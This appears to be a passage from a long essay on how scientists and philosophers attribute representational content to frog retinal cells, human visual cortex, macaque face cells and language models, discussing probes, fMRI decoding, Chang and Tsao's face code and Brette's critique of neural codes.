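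The frog example gives Egan's view some support. "Small dark moving thing" explains why the cell fires at pellets, and "food" explains why frogs have such a cell, so the two descriptions may answer different questions. But if content is a gloss, there is no fact about whether the cell's response to the pellet was an error apart from somebody's explanatory purpose. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* adds that, even on this view, someone must explain what makes a physical system eligible for a gloss.

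### Why a perfect probe couldn't choose

Suppose that in some pond, flies are the only food and the only small, dark, moving things. Three teams train probes on the same recordings. The first labels each moment by whether a fly is present, the second by whether food is present, and the third by whether a small, dark, moving thing is present. All three end up with the same list of ones and zeros, and training uses the labels only to measure the error in the probe's predictions. If the teams start with the same weights, they get the same probe with the same accuracy, but give it three different names. More recordings from this pond or a more powerful probe won't help decide which name is right.

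Intervening on the probe's direction won't help either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites Harding's argument that one such method, iterative null-space projection, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a rival. The method removes a probe's direction from the activations, trains a new probe and repeats. In the frog's case, if "fly" and "food" share a direction, removing one removes the other, so any change in behaviour fits both readings.

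Breaking the correlation can show what the cell responds to, but not what it represents. In the example from Pohl and colleagues, apples that are ripe while still green separate ripeness from colour. Pellets do the same for the frog, because they are small, dark and moving but are neither flies nor food. The cell fires at them, so a probe for "small dark moving thing" is now more accurate than a probe for "fly". But someone who thinks the cell represents flies also expects it to fire at pellets, and counts those firings as errors. The apple test works only if activity that follows colour can't represent ripeness, and Millikan would deny that. Probes for truth in language models face a similar difficulty, because most true sentences are also ones that people accept.

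To narrow down the cell's meaning further, a researcher has to look beyond the recordings, and theorists disagree about where to look. Suppose researchers discovered that the frog's ancestors lived on small beetles and never ate flies. The probe and its accuracy would stay the same. Millikan would give up "fly" but keep "food", and Shea presumably would too. Neander would ask which visible features of the beetles the eye evolved to respond to, and Dretske would need to know how reliably the cell's firing correlated with the presence of beetles while the cell was evolving. Fodor could ignore the discovery, because asymmetric dependence concerns what would set off the cell now if the connections were different. A structural theorist would study how the rest of the brain uses the map. Egan would ask what the researcher was trying to explain.

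### Training in place of evolution

Dretske's theory is hard to apply to a language model that learns only from text. People often mention coconuts when there are none nearby, so the word "coconut" is a poor indicator that coconuts are present. Theories based on function look more promising, because training, like natural selection, keeps or removes dispositions according to their results.

Williams uses Shea's account to work out what the results are. Pre-training scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token. It doesn't correct the most likely continuation when that continuation is false, so success at this stage means predicting probable text. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. This stage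 can make false answers rarer because they are false, so Williams concludes that giving true answers can become one of the model's tasks.

Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be failing at stating facts, even though it was predicting text well.

The second half of this argument is less secure than the first. People reward answers they believe to be true, so if they share a misconception, training will reward the misconception too. "True", "convincing to the raters" and "scored highly by the second network" are then rival descriptions of what training reinforced, much as "fly" and "food" are for the frog. Developers also train models with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, but "correct program" and "program that passes these tests" are rival descriptions too.

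Even if everyone agreed on the task, the content of a particular activation would still be unsettled. Williams notes that a model trained only to predict text might represent the real capitals as a step towards its prediction. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the right capital and then predict a wrong one. Or it might use only the statistics of which city names occur with which country names.

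Williams suggests an experiment to decide between these two possibilities. It uses cases where geography and word statistics probably differ. For example, writers may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital. Researchers would adjust a layer's activations to match the real relations more closely, then to match the word statistics instead, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a model trained only on prediction, better performance means giving higher probability to the text people actually write.

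In the nearest existing experiment, from 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read cities' latitude and longitude from two models' activations. When they pushed the activations away from the values that matched a city's true position, the models became worse at naming its country. This shows that the models used something in those activations. But Williams points out that neither model had learned from human feedback, so true answers were the wrong measure of success. Williams also notes that Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival structure of word statistics.

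### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of a person. The copy, called Swampman, behaves just as the person would but has no history of selection or learning, so on classical teleosemantics its inner states represent nothing.

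Many people find this hard to believe. One defence is that these theories are meant to describe the nature of content, much as chemistry describes the nature of water, and being able to recognise thoughts doesn't make anyone an expert on their nature. Shea instead concedes that Swampman, though it has no settled content at first, gains it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Landau and Keren find this concession useful for AI. If learning can supply functions in this way, a language model's lack of evolutionary ancestors needn't prevent it from representing things.

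In the corresponding case for a network, a random number generator produces the exact weights of a trained model by chance. Every probe would score the same on the two networks, and every intervention would have the same effects. Shea's concession helps less here than with Swampman, because developers usually stop updating a language model's weights once they release it. The random network could answer questions for years without learning from any of them. It might still acquire functions if people kept it running because its answers were good, since Shea also counts contributions to a system's own persistence. An ordinary copy of a trained model doesn't raise this problem, because its weights result from the original's training. But anyone who holds a historical theory needs to know what that training rewarded, and developers of commercial models rarely publish this in full.

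## Reading the orientation of lines from human visual cortex

Researchers know what makes the frog's cell fire but disagree about what its firing means. Scans of human brains raise a more basic problem, because a decoder can succeed when nobody knows what it is responding to. In the best-studied example, from April 2005, two groups reported on the same day that they could use a scan of a person's visual cortex to predict the tilt of the lines that person was looking at.

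### Two experiments with striped patterns

Both groups used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels, here three millimetres on a side, and records one number for each. The list of these numbers is the activation given to the probe.

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people a ring filled with parallel stripes (a grating). In each 16-second trial, the stripes had one of eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and flashed on and off. The stripes shifted randomly between flashes, so no spot was reliably darker for one orientation than for another. Each person saw every orientation 20 to 24 times.

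The decoder used 400 voxels from V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex. It had a linear detector for each orientation and output the orientation whose detector gave the highest score. Kamitani and Tong cross-validated it by training it on all the scanning runs but one, predicting the orientations in the remaining run, and repeating this for each run.

The decoder's root mean square errors for the four people were 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees, compared with 52.8 degrees for random guessing. When it was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring orientation. The decoding rule was also stable over weeks. For two of the people, Kamitani and Tong trained a decoder on one day's scans and tested it on another day's, 31 or 40 days apart, and the error rose by a degree or less.

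They then trained a decoder on single gratings and tested it on two overlaid gratings, while the person watched one of the two for small changes in the width of its stripes. The decoder picked the grating the person was attending to almost 80% of the time, although the picture was the same whichever grating they attended to.

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, used only two gratings, tilted 45 degrees to the left or right, and up to 100 voxels from V1. After training on seven of eight runs, their classifier identified from a single brain image which grating the person was seeing, with about 80% accuracy. The best single voxel gave about 60%, and the average activity of V1 didn't differ between the gratings. Neuroscientists call this kind of method multivariate pattern analysis because it uses the pattern across many voxels instead of their average.

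Voxels that each carry very little information about orientation can together predict it well. If a voxel's response is on average 0.2 higher for right-tilted stripes than for left-tilted ones, and noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess from that voxel alone is right about 54% of the time. Adding up 100 such voxels with independent noise, with the sign reversed for any that prefer the left, increases the gap between the two averages to 20 but the standard deviation only to 10. The best guess is then right about 84% of the time. This result does not depend on what gave each voxel its small preference.

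In a second experiment, Haynes and Rees showed each grating for only 17 milliseconds, between much longer flashes of a pattern that masked it. People asked which way the hidden stripes tilted were right 50.3% of the time, which is chance. The classifier was right about 57% of the time. Haynes and Rees concluded that V1 can represent an orientation that the person can't use even for a simple choice. It is odd to call this a representation if representing requires use. Haynes and Rees cite earlier experiments in which gratings too fine to see affected how people saw later ones, so the visual system seems to use some information about invisible lines. But those experiments don't show that it uses the information the classifier found.

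### Three explanations of the signal

It is puzzling that either decoder worked. In V1, cells that prefer the same orientation are grouped into orientation columns, and columns for different orientations lie next to one another (de Lange and Ekman, 2018, *Framing orientation selectivity*). In humans, the arrangement repeats about every two millimetres (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018, *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*). A three-millimetre voxel, which contains roughly 40,000 neurons by the estimate in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, therefore covers columns for every orientation, so one would expect it to respond about equally to all gratings.

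Both 2005 papers suggested that the columns are slightly irregular, so a voxel may happen to contain a few more cells of one preference than another. Kamitani and Tong tested this by simulation. They sampled 100,000 artificial columns with 100 voxels, and moved the voxels slightly on each trial to imitate head movements. Decoding was poor when the columns were perfectly regular, but much like the decoding from real brains when they were slightly irregular. The simulation shows that uneven sampling could produce the signal, but doesn't establish that it is the actual source.

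Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, proposed a simpler source. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, and they found a coarse map of orientation preference that lines up with it. Voxels for places directly above or below the point a person is looking at tend to respond most strongly to vertical lines, and voxels for places to the left or right tend to respond most strongly to horizontal ones. Because these lines point towards the centre of gaze, the pattern is called a radial bias. It extends across all of V1, so a scanner could detect it without picking up any signal from the columns.

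The 2005 studies had tested for such a bias. Haynes and Rees found no difference between the parts of their gratings that pointed towards the centre and the parts that ran around it. Kamitani and Tong divided the visual field into 16 slices and gave every slice the same average response on every trial. This should remove a radial bias, but the mean error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues also concluded, in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (2013), that decoding can work without a map of this kind.

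In 2014 Thomas Carlson suggested that the edges of the picture might be responsible. Where the stripes stop, the image contains more than their own orientation. In a ring-shaped picture, the response near the edge is stronger where stripes meet the edge at a right angle than where they run along it. Vertical stripes meet the ring's edge at a right angle at the top and bottom, so the result looks just like a radial bias.

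Roth, Heeger and Merriam tested this first on a computer model of V1. At each place in the model, they added up the responses of cells tuned to all orientations, so that no place could have a preference of its own. When they gave the model ring-shaped gratings, the totals still showed a radial bias. They then scanned people viewing gratings through two kinds of frame, one made of concentric rings and the other of wedges. As the model predicted, changing the frame turned the voxels' preferences by 90 degrees.

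A decoder trained with one frame and tested with the other did worse than chance. When Roth and colleagues shifted the orientation labels for one frame by 90 degrees, the decoder did almost as well as one trained and tested on the same frame, so it had tended to misclassify horizontal lines as vertical. The people in the scanner presumably still saw horizontal lines as horizontal, so the error was in the decoder, not in their visual system. The decoder clearly fails the stability test. Kamitani and Tong's rule had lasted 40 days, but the picture had the same ring shape on both days.

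Kamitani and Tong tried to limit the effect of edges by choosing voxels that responded to a slightly smaller ring than the one that held the stripes. The margin was only half a degree of visual angle on the inside and one degree on the outside, which may not exclude every voxel that responds to the edges. Their attention experiment doesn't rule out an effect of edges either, because attending to one grating could strengthen all the responses it causes, including those at its edges. However, Carlson himself was among the researchers who reported in 2017 that activity related to edges isn't necessary to explain orientation decoding.

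In the latest major test, *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) used scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs instead of gratings. They fitted two models to each voxel. Both could respond to contrast and fine detail, and so to edge effects, but only the second could weight orientations differently. After they removed everything the first model could explain, a smooth and roughly radial map of orientation preference remained. Uneven sampling of columns should have produced a scattered pattern instead.

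This is good evidence that V1 has a coarse orientation map of its own, but Roth, Kay and Merriam go further and write that it settles the debate. The map's effect was small. On new photographs, both models explained about 3.1% of the variation in the voxels' responses, and orientation helped mainly in voxels with a clean signal. The photographs also can't show what the 2005 decoders had picked up from gratings. Edges can clearly dominate the signal, and the radial map probably adds something. Uneven columns may contribute too, but the direct evidence for them is the weakest of the three.

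### Motion

Decoding orientation from V1 agreed with recordings from animals' cells, which had shown decades earlier that V1 handles orientation. For motion, however, ranking areas by decoding accuracy ranks them wrongly. V5/MT+ is specialised for motion, and most of its cells respond to a particular direction. Fewer than half of V1's cells do, and V1 has no columns for direction. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI in 2009, they got 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+.

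*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) cites a later study for the likely reason that the decoder did better on motion in V1 than in V5/MT+. That study found a coarse directional bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbours that is absent from V5/MT+. *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues* notes that decoders often do better on motion in V1 than in MT+, presumably because of similar coarse biases.

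### The argument for the decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein use these results against the decoder's dictum, the claim that decodability is strong evidence of representation. They found that neuroscientists rely on it in individual studies and reviews but seldom defend it, so they reconstructed the argument for it themselves, roughly as follows.

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about them.
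2. If groups of neurons use a code, what they represent must be decodable, because the brain has to decode it too.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers work enough like the brain's own decoding that whatever they can extract is in a usable format.
5. So if a linear classifier can extract some information, that is good evidence that the activity represents it.

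Step 2 assumes that brains use codes, which is disputed for monkeys' face cells. Even if they do, it follows only that represented information can be decoded, and the dictum depends on the converse. Step 3 is close to Dretske's theory but adds format. As with the network layers that Alain and Bengio probed, later visual areas can't add to the information that leaves the eye, but they can put it in a more usable format.

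The argument depends mostly on step 4. A simple model of a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can read a property from a pattern of activity, a single cell that received the pattern could in principle read it too. Some neuroscientists go further and define a property as explicitly represented if it can be read out with a linear combination of the neurons' activities.

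### Why linear classifiers are greedy

Neuroscientists already rejected this argument for more powerful classifiers. Kamitani and Tong warned that a nonlinear method could extract orientation even if no voxel had any preference for one, by building its own orientation filters from the data. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers have a milder form of the same fault. They call these classifiers "informationally greedy", meaning that they will use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

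The orientation decoders illustrate this, since people who knew a great deal about V1 still couldn't say what the classifier was using. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a simulation in which Davis and colleagues created a signal that didn't depend on a pattern across voxels. The standard averaging analysis missed the signal, but a classifier decoded it reliably. A classifier can therefore succeed without having found a pattern.

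Step 4 is also weak because, although a cell might well compute a weighted sum, no cell receives the classifier's inputs, which are blood-oxygen readings from voxels spread across V1. The similarity between a classifier and a neuron shows at most that the brain could read the property if the firing of cells that connect to a common target carried the same information.

Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the dictum is false. I think they are right if the emphasis falls on "strong evidence". Successful decoding still shows that the activity is related to the property, and it can support a claim about representation when other evidence also supports that claim. But the experiment with the two frames shows that the classifier adds little evidence by itself. Although V1 does represent orientation, the decoder trained on V1 predicted orientation largely by means of the frame.

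Some studies avoid the problem by drawing conclusions about where processing happens, which doesn't require the classifier to have found the brain's own code. Harrison and Tong, for example, could decode a grating from V1 while people were holding it in memory, and took this as a sign that memory recruits V1. Researchers who probe language models also worry about how much a classifier contributes by itself, and they use control tasks to measure it.

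### Two replies and a proposed repair

The dictum faces counterexamples even if it is restricted to the regions where decoding works best. The restriction fits category information, which can be decoded from early visual areas but much better from the part of the brain that specialises in recognising objects. It doesn't fit the motion result, where decoding works better in the less specialised region. The restriction would also suggest that a region where decoding fails doesn't represent the property. But Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single cells in monkeys, and found regions where cells carried strong information about whose face the monkey was seeing, although a classifier could find none in the scans.

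The other reply is to require that decoding predict behaviour. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) did this with a task in which people judged shapes. They could decode a shape's category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects. Decoding from the lateral occipital complex worked only when people answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas worked equally well whether or not they did. This suggests that people's answers depended only on the information in the lateral occipital complex.

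Ritchie and colleagues accept that such results help, but they don't think they are enough. A region can carry information that reliably correlates with what the brain uses without being the source of what it uses. Early visual activity affects all later processing, so it may predict a person's judgement of a shape even if the early areas represent only simple features such as brightness and orientation. The early activity would contain information about the shape, but later stages would have to transform it before the brain could use it to recognise the shape.

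They propose linking the structure of the activity to behaviour through a psychological model. Psychologists represent people's judgements as a space in which things that seem alike lie close together. Researchers can construct a similar space from brain activity by measuring how much the patterns for each pair of pictures differ, and then compare the two spaces. Sha and colleagues did this with pictures of animals and objects. In the regions where the two spaces matched, a gradual scale from less to more animate described the activity better than a sharp division between living and non-living things. A classifier trained on two categories could have succeeded without revealing the gradual scale.

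The second example also uses a linear classifier, but tests whether it can predict how quickly people respond. A standard theory of decision-making predicts that people respond faster to clear cases than to borderline ones. If the brain draws a boundary between categories roughly where the classifier does, people should be slower when the pattern of activity lies near the classifier's boundary. Carlson and Ritchie found this in two studies of how quickly people categorise objects.

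This is a more demanding test than accuracy, because a greedy classifier could exploit many differences that give no reason to expect the right order of response times. Ritchie and colleagues say only that it points the way forward. Their caution seems justified, because their objection to simple predictions of behaviour applies here too. A picture that is hard to make out could bring the activity in several regions closer to the boundary and also slow the person's response, even if the response depended on only one of those regions.

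## Face cells in monkeys and the dispute over neural codes

A decoder trained on brain scans can predict the tilt of a line without anyone knowing which signal it uses. With recordings from single cells, researchers can do better and write a formula that predicts how strongly a cell will fire at a new picture. The best-known formula of this kind is for face cells, which fire more for faces than for other things. In macaque monkeys, these cells lie in clusters called face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) recorded from about 200 face cells in a middle group of patches (ML/MF) and an anterior patch (AM).

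### Fifty numbers for a face

Chang and Tsao first described each face with a list of 50 numbers. To develop this system, they marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs from an online database, then used principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas* (2020), which used a similar method to study artificial networks, describes the two halves of the list. Twenty-five numbers describe shape, meaning where the landmarks are. The other 25 describe appearance, meaning what remains after a computer has warped each picture to put its landmarks in their average positions, such as the texture and tone of the skin. Changing the first shape number alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. Software can turn any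 list of 50 numbers into a picture, so Chang and Tsao could show the monkeys faces made from random lists.

A simple formula then described each cell. In the notation of *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), it is

r = c·f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f is the face's 50 numbers, c is a list of 50 weights called the cell's preferred axis, and c₀ is a constant. This is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes, but it goes from the picture to the activity instead of from the activity to a label. Chang and Tsao estimated c by averaging the faces they had shown, giving more weight to those that made the cell fire more. An average cell depended on about six of the 50 numbers. In ML/MF these were mostly shape numbers and in AM mostly appearance numbers, though both areas contained some cells of each type.

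Suppose each face were described by only two numbers, and one cell has c = (3, 4) and c₀ = 10. It fires 20 times a second at the face (2, 1). A second cell with c = (1, −1) and c₀ = 5 fires 6 times a second. From these two rates, we can solve 3x + 4y = 10 and x − y = 1 to recover the face. Similarly, 50 noiseless cells with sufficiently different axes would determine all 50 numbers. Real cells are noisy, but Chang and Tsao recorded from about 200, which was enough to reconstruct with high accuracy the faces the monkeys had seen.

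The formula also predicts which changes to a face will not affect a cell's firing rate. If the first number goes up by 4 and the second goes down by 3, the first cell's rate changes by 12 − 12 = 0. The face is now (6, −2), which may look very different from (2, 1), but the cell should still fire 20 times a second. Real cells behaved this way. *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation* (2024) summarises the result by saying that each cell responded to changes along a single axis and not to changes along axes at right angles to it.

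### What the formula adds to a classifier

This last test distinguishes that rule from another possible one, under which a cell would be tuned to one particular face and fire less the more a face differs from it. A cell tuned to the face at (2, 1) would fire less at (6, −2). A classifier trained to tell two faces apart could succeed with either kind of cell.

A classifier needs only some difference between its classes, so one that seemed to detect the tilt of a picture's lines could have been using the picture's edges. The face formula has to predict a cell's firing rate for every face in a continuous range, and the rates of all the cells together have to be enough to reconstruct the face. An accidental correlation would rarely do both. The software also chose each number in a face's list randomly and independently. Width and skin texture might be correlated in real faces, but they were not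 in these, so a cell that responded only to texture would not seem to respond to width.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim, widely repeated in the press, that Chang and Tsao had cracked the code for recognising faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that many cells together identify a face, and that the rival idea of a single cell for each known person is a straw man. This seems fair as history, but the test with changes at right angles also counts against a more serious rival, the idea that each cell responds more strongly the closer a face is to the cell's preferred face.

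The 50 numbers are not unique. As with the output layer of a language model, one can mix them with an invertible matrix and adjust the weights to match without changing any predicted rate. The formula's success therefore doesn't show that the brain treats hairline, face width and eye height as a unit. However, this mixing doesn't alter which changes to a face leave a cell's rate the same. For a pure shape cell, these include any change of skin tone that leaves the landmarks in place. The difference between shape cells and appearance cells is therefore a fact about the cells and doesn't depend on which numbers one uses to describe faces.

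### Does the formula fix what the cells represent?

Frances Egan regards content as a gloss that theorists add to an account of what a cell computes. She holds that content could explain something only if it met two conditions. First, scientists would have to use content to distinguish kinds of state, so that a change in content would be a change in the system. Second, content would have to be determined by some natural relation rather than by the scientist's communicative purposes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both conditions and argues that the content of face cells meets them.

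On the first condition, Heemskerk points out that shape cells and appearance cells compute the same mathematical function, a weighted sum of 50 inputs. Chang and Tsao themselves wrote that the areas use the same coding scheme to encode different axes. So the two types of cell must differ in their content. One could reply that they compute different functions because their weights differ. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights. They come from measuring how the cell responds to features of actual faces, and without those features they are an arbitrary list that does not explain how anyone is recognised.

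Egan has a good answer to this. On her view, a complete theory already includes facts about which things in the environment a state reliably varies with. She can use these facts to say that one type of cell varies with landmarks and the other with texture, without calling either relation content.

Heemskerk replies that reliable variation is too broad a criterion. Faces usually come with hands, so a face cell's activity varies with the presence of hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face. Two limits in the system narrow the choice. Cells can encode only what the earlier stages can discriminate, and later stages can use only what they can decode. Heemskerk illustrates the second limit with a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A researcher could use its firing rate to distinguish the colours, but if the neurons it feeds treat every rate above 50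 as 50, the brain can't, and the difference is not part of the content.

These limits exclude many rival descriptions of what a cell represents, including some that are consistent with a researcher's decoder. They also give the cells surprising contents. According to Heemskerk, the cells don't represent faces at all, because "face" has no technical definition in Chang and Tsao's theory. A shape cell represents a range of highly specific arrangements of landmarks, and talk of faces is the kind of gloss that Egan describes. But the limits can't separate two properties if the same earlier cells detect both and the same later cells respond to both, as happens when every stimulus with a certain arrangement of landmarks is also a face. Heemskerk considers some remaining indeterminacy harmless, provided that the rival descriptions pick out the same phenomena.

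The argument also assumes that the brain decodes faces from these cells with a linear method, which Chang and Tsao did not test. They showed that researchers can decode faces this way and suggested that the brain probably does the same. Heemskerk acknowledges that this is a hypothesis. Until someone confirms it, we can use the second limit to say what would determine the cells' content, but not yet what that content is.

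### Brette's case against neural codes

Heemskerk and Egan both assume that face cells compute with something like Chang and Tsao's formula. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues against the idea of a neural code more generally. The article drew 27 published commentaries, and Brette answered many of them in *Neural coding* (2019).

Brette's first objection is that a cell's activity depends on details of the experiment that the activity doesn't convey. Cells in the first visual area change their tuning according to the task an animal is performing, so the same firing rate can correspond to different orientations in different tasks. The researchers who reported this suggested that higher areas can interpret the signal correctly because they sent the instructions for the task. Brette asks what happens when several higher areas send instructions to the same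 cell. Many sensory cells also adapt, firing less when a stimulus stays the same. Brette points out that adaptation lets a cell transmit more information, as neuroscientists often say it does, only if the receiver has information about how the code has changed. Someone would have to show that later cells compensate in exactly the right way.

However, a code's dependence on context can be harmless if the receiver has that context. For example, the codon UGA doesn't indicate whether it is in a mitochondrion, but the local transfer RNAs still read it correctly. So Brette's objection is decisive against researchers who measure a tuning curve under one set of conditions and treat it as a fixed dictionary, but it leaves open whether the brain supplies the missing context.

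The second objection is that a code gets its meaning from things that someone already understands. Chang and Tsao could turn firing rates into a picture because they had the photographs, the landmarks and the software, none of which the monkey's brain has. In their commentary, Mirski and Bickhard argue that an encoding always needs an interpreter who already knows both the code and what it stands for. A theory of the mind is supposed to explain that knowledge, so explaining it with encodings leads to an infinite regress.

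As a solution, Lehky and Sereno proposed that the relations among the responses of large groups of cells form an "intrinsic" code that needs no outside reference. Brette replies that it is an observer who compares the responses. Two similar faces may evoke similar responses without anything in the brain representing the similarity. De-Wit and colleagues instead suggested asking what the rest of the brain can decode, rather than what the experimenter can. Brette objects that decoding a signal means turning it back into the original message, whereas neurons only turn spikes into more spikes.

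This seems right about decoding in the literal sense, but a receiver can apply a rule without recovering or understanding a message. Transfer RNAs apply the genetic code without any knowledge of codons or amino acids. If later cells respond to a shape cell's firing in ways that suit the shape of the face, they too are applying a rule. Brette's position is close to this one. He keeps the word "representation" and is sympathetic to Cisek's proposal that spikes correspond to aspects of the world because they help an animal deal with the world, rather than because they describe it.

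Brette's last objection is that a firing rate is a measurement a researcher makes over some period, while a spike is an event that causes effects in other cells at a particular moment. Those cells may in turn affect the one that fired. Describing the brain as a series of codes makes it what Brette calls a bureaucracy, in which each office reads a form, fills in another and passes it on.

Brette illustrates what this misses with a car park that has ten spaces for twelve employees. People who arrive early always find a space. If a latecomer starts arriving early, they find one too, so observation and intervention both indicate that arriving early causes a person to find a space. The boss therefore tells everyone to come earlier, which can't work with only ten spaces. Barack and Jaegle defended coding by arguing that simple one-way relations between pairs of parts are compatible with the whole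 system being circular. Brette answers with the example of three gears that all touch one another, which can't turn even though any two of them could.

The car park example shows that the use test can mislead people about a system, even when the result of intervening on one component is true. But arriving early does get an individual a space, and changing a cell's activity can likewise reveal what that cell contributes under normal conditions.

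Brette's most damaging example comes from hearing. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds largely by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Researchers found brainstem cells whose firing rate followed the difference in loudness, and for decades they took these cells to encode it by subtracting one ear's signal from the other's. In 2018 Franken and colleagues reported that experimenters had mistakenly been recording local cells. They had missed the cells that send signals on to other areas, which fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side. Brette blames the idea of a neural code for sustaining the standard model based on those recordings.

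Several commentators think Brette goes too far in rejecting the coding metaphor. Gallistel argues that an animal steering by the sun must subtract the sun's current direction from its intended course, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette replies that the behaviour shows only that the animal acts as if it did this calculation, which leaves open what its neurons do. Garson defends the metaphor because it led Edgar Adrian, a pioneer of recording from nerves, to ask how firing relates to the strength of a stimulus. Brette points out that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other.

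### Other objects, familiar faces and the passage of time

Face cells are a good test of Brette's first objection because they also respond to some extent to things that aren't faces. Bao and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the inferotemporal cortex is laid out as a map of a general object space, whose two main dimensions run roughly from animate to inanimate and from stubby to spiky. On this view, face patches are the part of the map for stubby, animate-looking things. A face cell should then have the same preferred axis whether researchers measure it with faces or with other objects.

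*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that a face cell's axis for objects is uncorrelated with its axis for faces. The researchers described a large set of faces and objects with numbers from AlexNet, an artificial image classifier, and measured each cell's axis separately for faces and for objects. The object axes all pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie, which would be useful for detecting a face. The face axes varied more from cell to cell, which would be useful for telling faces apart.

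When a face appeared, a cell first followed its object axis, then switched about 100 milliseconds later. The same firing rate can therefore go with different features at 80 milliseconds and at 150, and the rate alone isn't enough to determine which rule applies. This is Brette's point about neural codes. But the switch is orderly, and later areas could use the early responses to determine that a face is present, and therefore which rule will apply next, though the switch itself doesn't show that they do.

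Chang and Tsao also derived their formula from responses to unfamiliar faces. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* tested it on faces the monkeys knew well, and found that in AM the preferred axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces diverged late in the response. Anyone decoding these cells therefore has to know whether the picture shows a face, how long ago it appeared and whether the monkey knows the face.

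A decoding rule can also fail just because time passes. In representational drift, cells gradually change what they respond to although the animal's surroundings and behaviour stay much the same. Schoonover and colleagues showed this in 2021 by recording for weeks from a part of the mouse brain that receives signals about smell. On any given day, a linear classifier could tell from the activity which odour was present, but a classifier trained on the first day was close to chance 32 days later. If the mice could still recognise the odours, then either the cells downstream adjusted to the changes, or they relied on some combination of signals that had stayed the same, or another region handled the recognition. In any case, the result rules out a fixed decoding rule for the recorded cells.

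Face cells seem steadier. In 2014 McMahon and colleagues tracked individual cells in another face patch and found that some responded to almost the same pictures for as much as a year. So drift isn't common to all neurons and doesn't rule out codes everywhere. For face cells, changes of stimulus within a fraction of a second threaten stability more than changes over months do.

### Four dimensions of evidence

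The published version of the framework by Pohl and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026, sorts evidence of this kind along four dimensions. Let s be the feature of interest, r the neural response and n any other feature. Sensitivity is the 0-to-1 scale behind the decodability test. Specificity turns it round and asks how much of the variation in r is due to s:

sensitivity = I(s;r)/H(s)

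specificity = I(s;r)/H(r)

Suppose half of all faces are wide and half are narrow, and a cell has four equally common firing rates, two for wide faces and two for narrow ones. The rate always reveals the width, so sensitivity is 1. But the rate has two bits of entropy, and width accounts for only one, so specificity is 0.5. Decoders mainly measure sensitivity, and models that predict activity from a stimulus mainly measure specificity. Chang and Tsao's study is unusually informative because it used both methods.

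Invariance is about what causes the rest of the variation:

invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s)

If skin tone determines which of the two rates for wide faces the cell produces, and likewise for narrow faces, then the cell's invariance to skin tone is 0. If random noise determines the rate within each pair instead, the invariance is 1. Specificity and invariance help describe what later visual areas add. Researchers can decode an object's category even from early areas, but cells in later areas tend to be more specific to the category and more invariant to position, orientation and lighting.

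The fourth dimension, functionality, corresponds to the use test. In the clearest case that Pohl and colleagues describe, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated cells that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

An earlier draft, *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), presented the four as what scientists try to establish when they claim that a response represents something. The published version calls them dimensions and warns that a high position on them isn't automatically stronger evidence. The warning is sensible, since a cell could be highly sensitive and specific to a feature that nothing else in the brain uses.

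Critics think the framework still requires too little. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* reports that John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that scientists could explain and predict just as much by calling a neural state a "causal mediator", something that links a stimulus to behaviour without representing anything. They would reserve "representation" for states that higher-level computations consume in the right way. Kenneth Aizawa objects on different grounds that scientists needn't start from correlations, because they can infer representations from the behaviour these would explain, as they do with other unseen causes.

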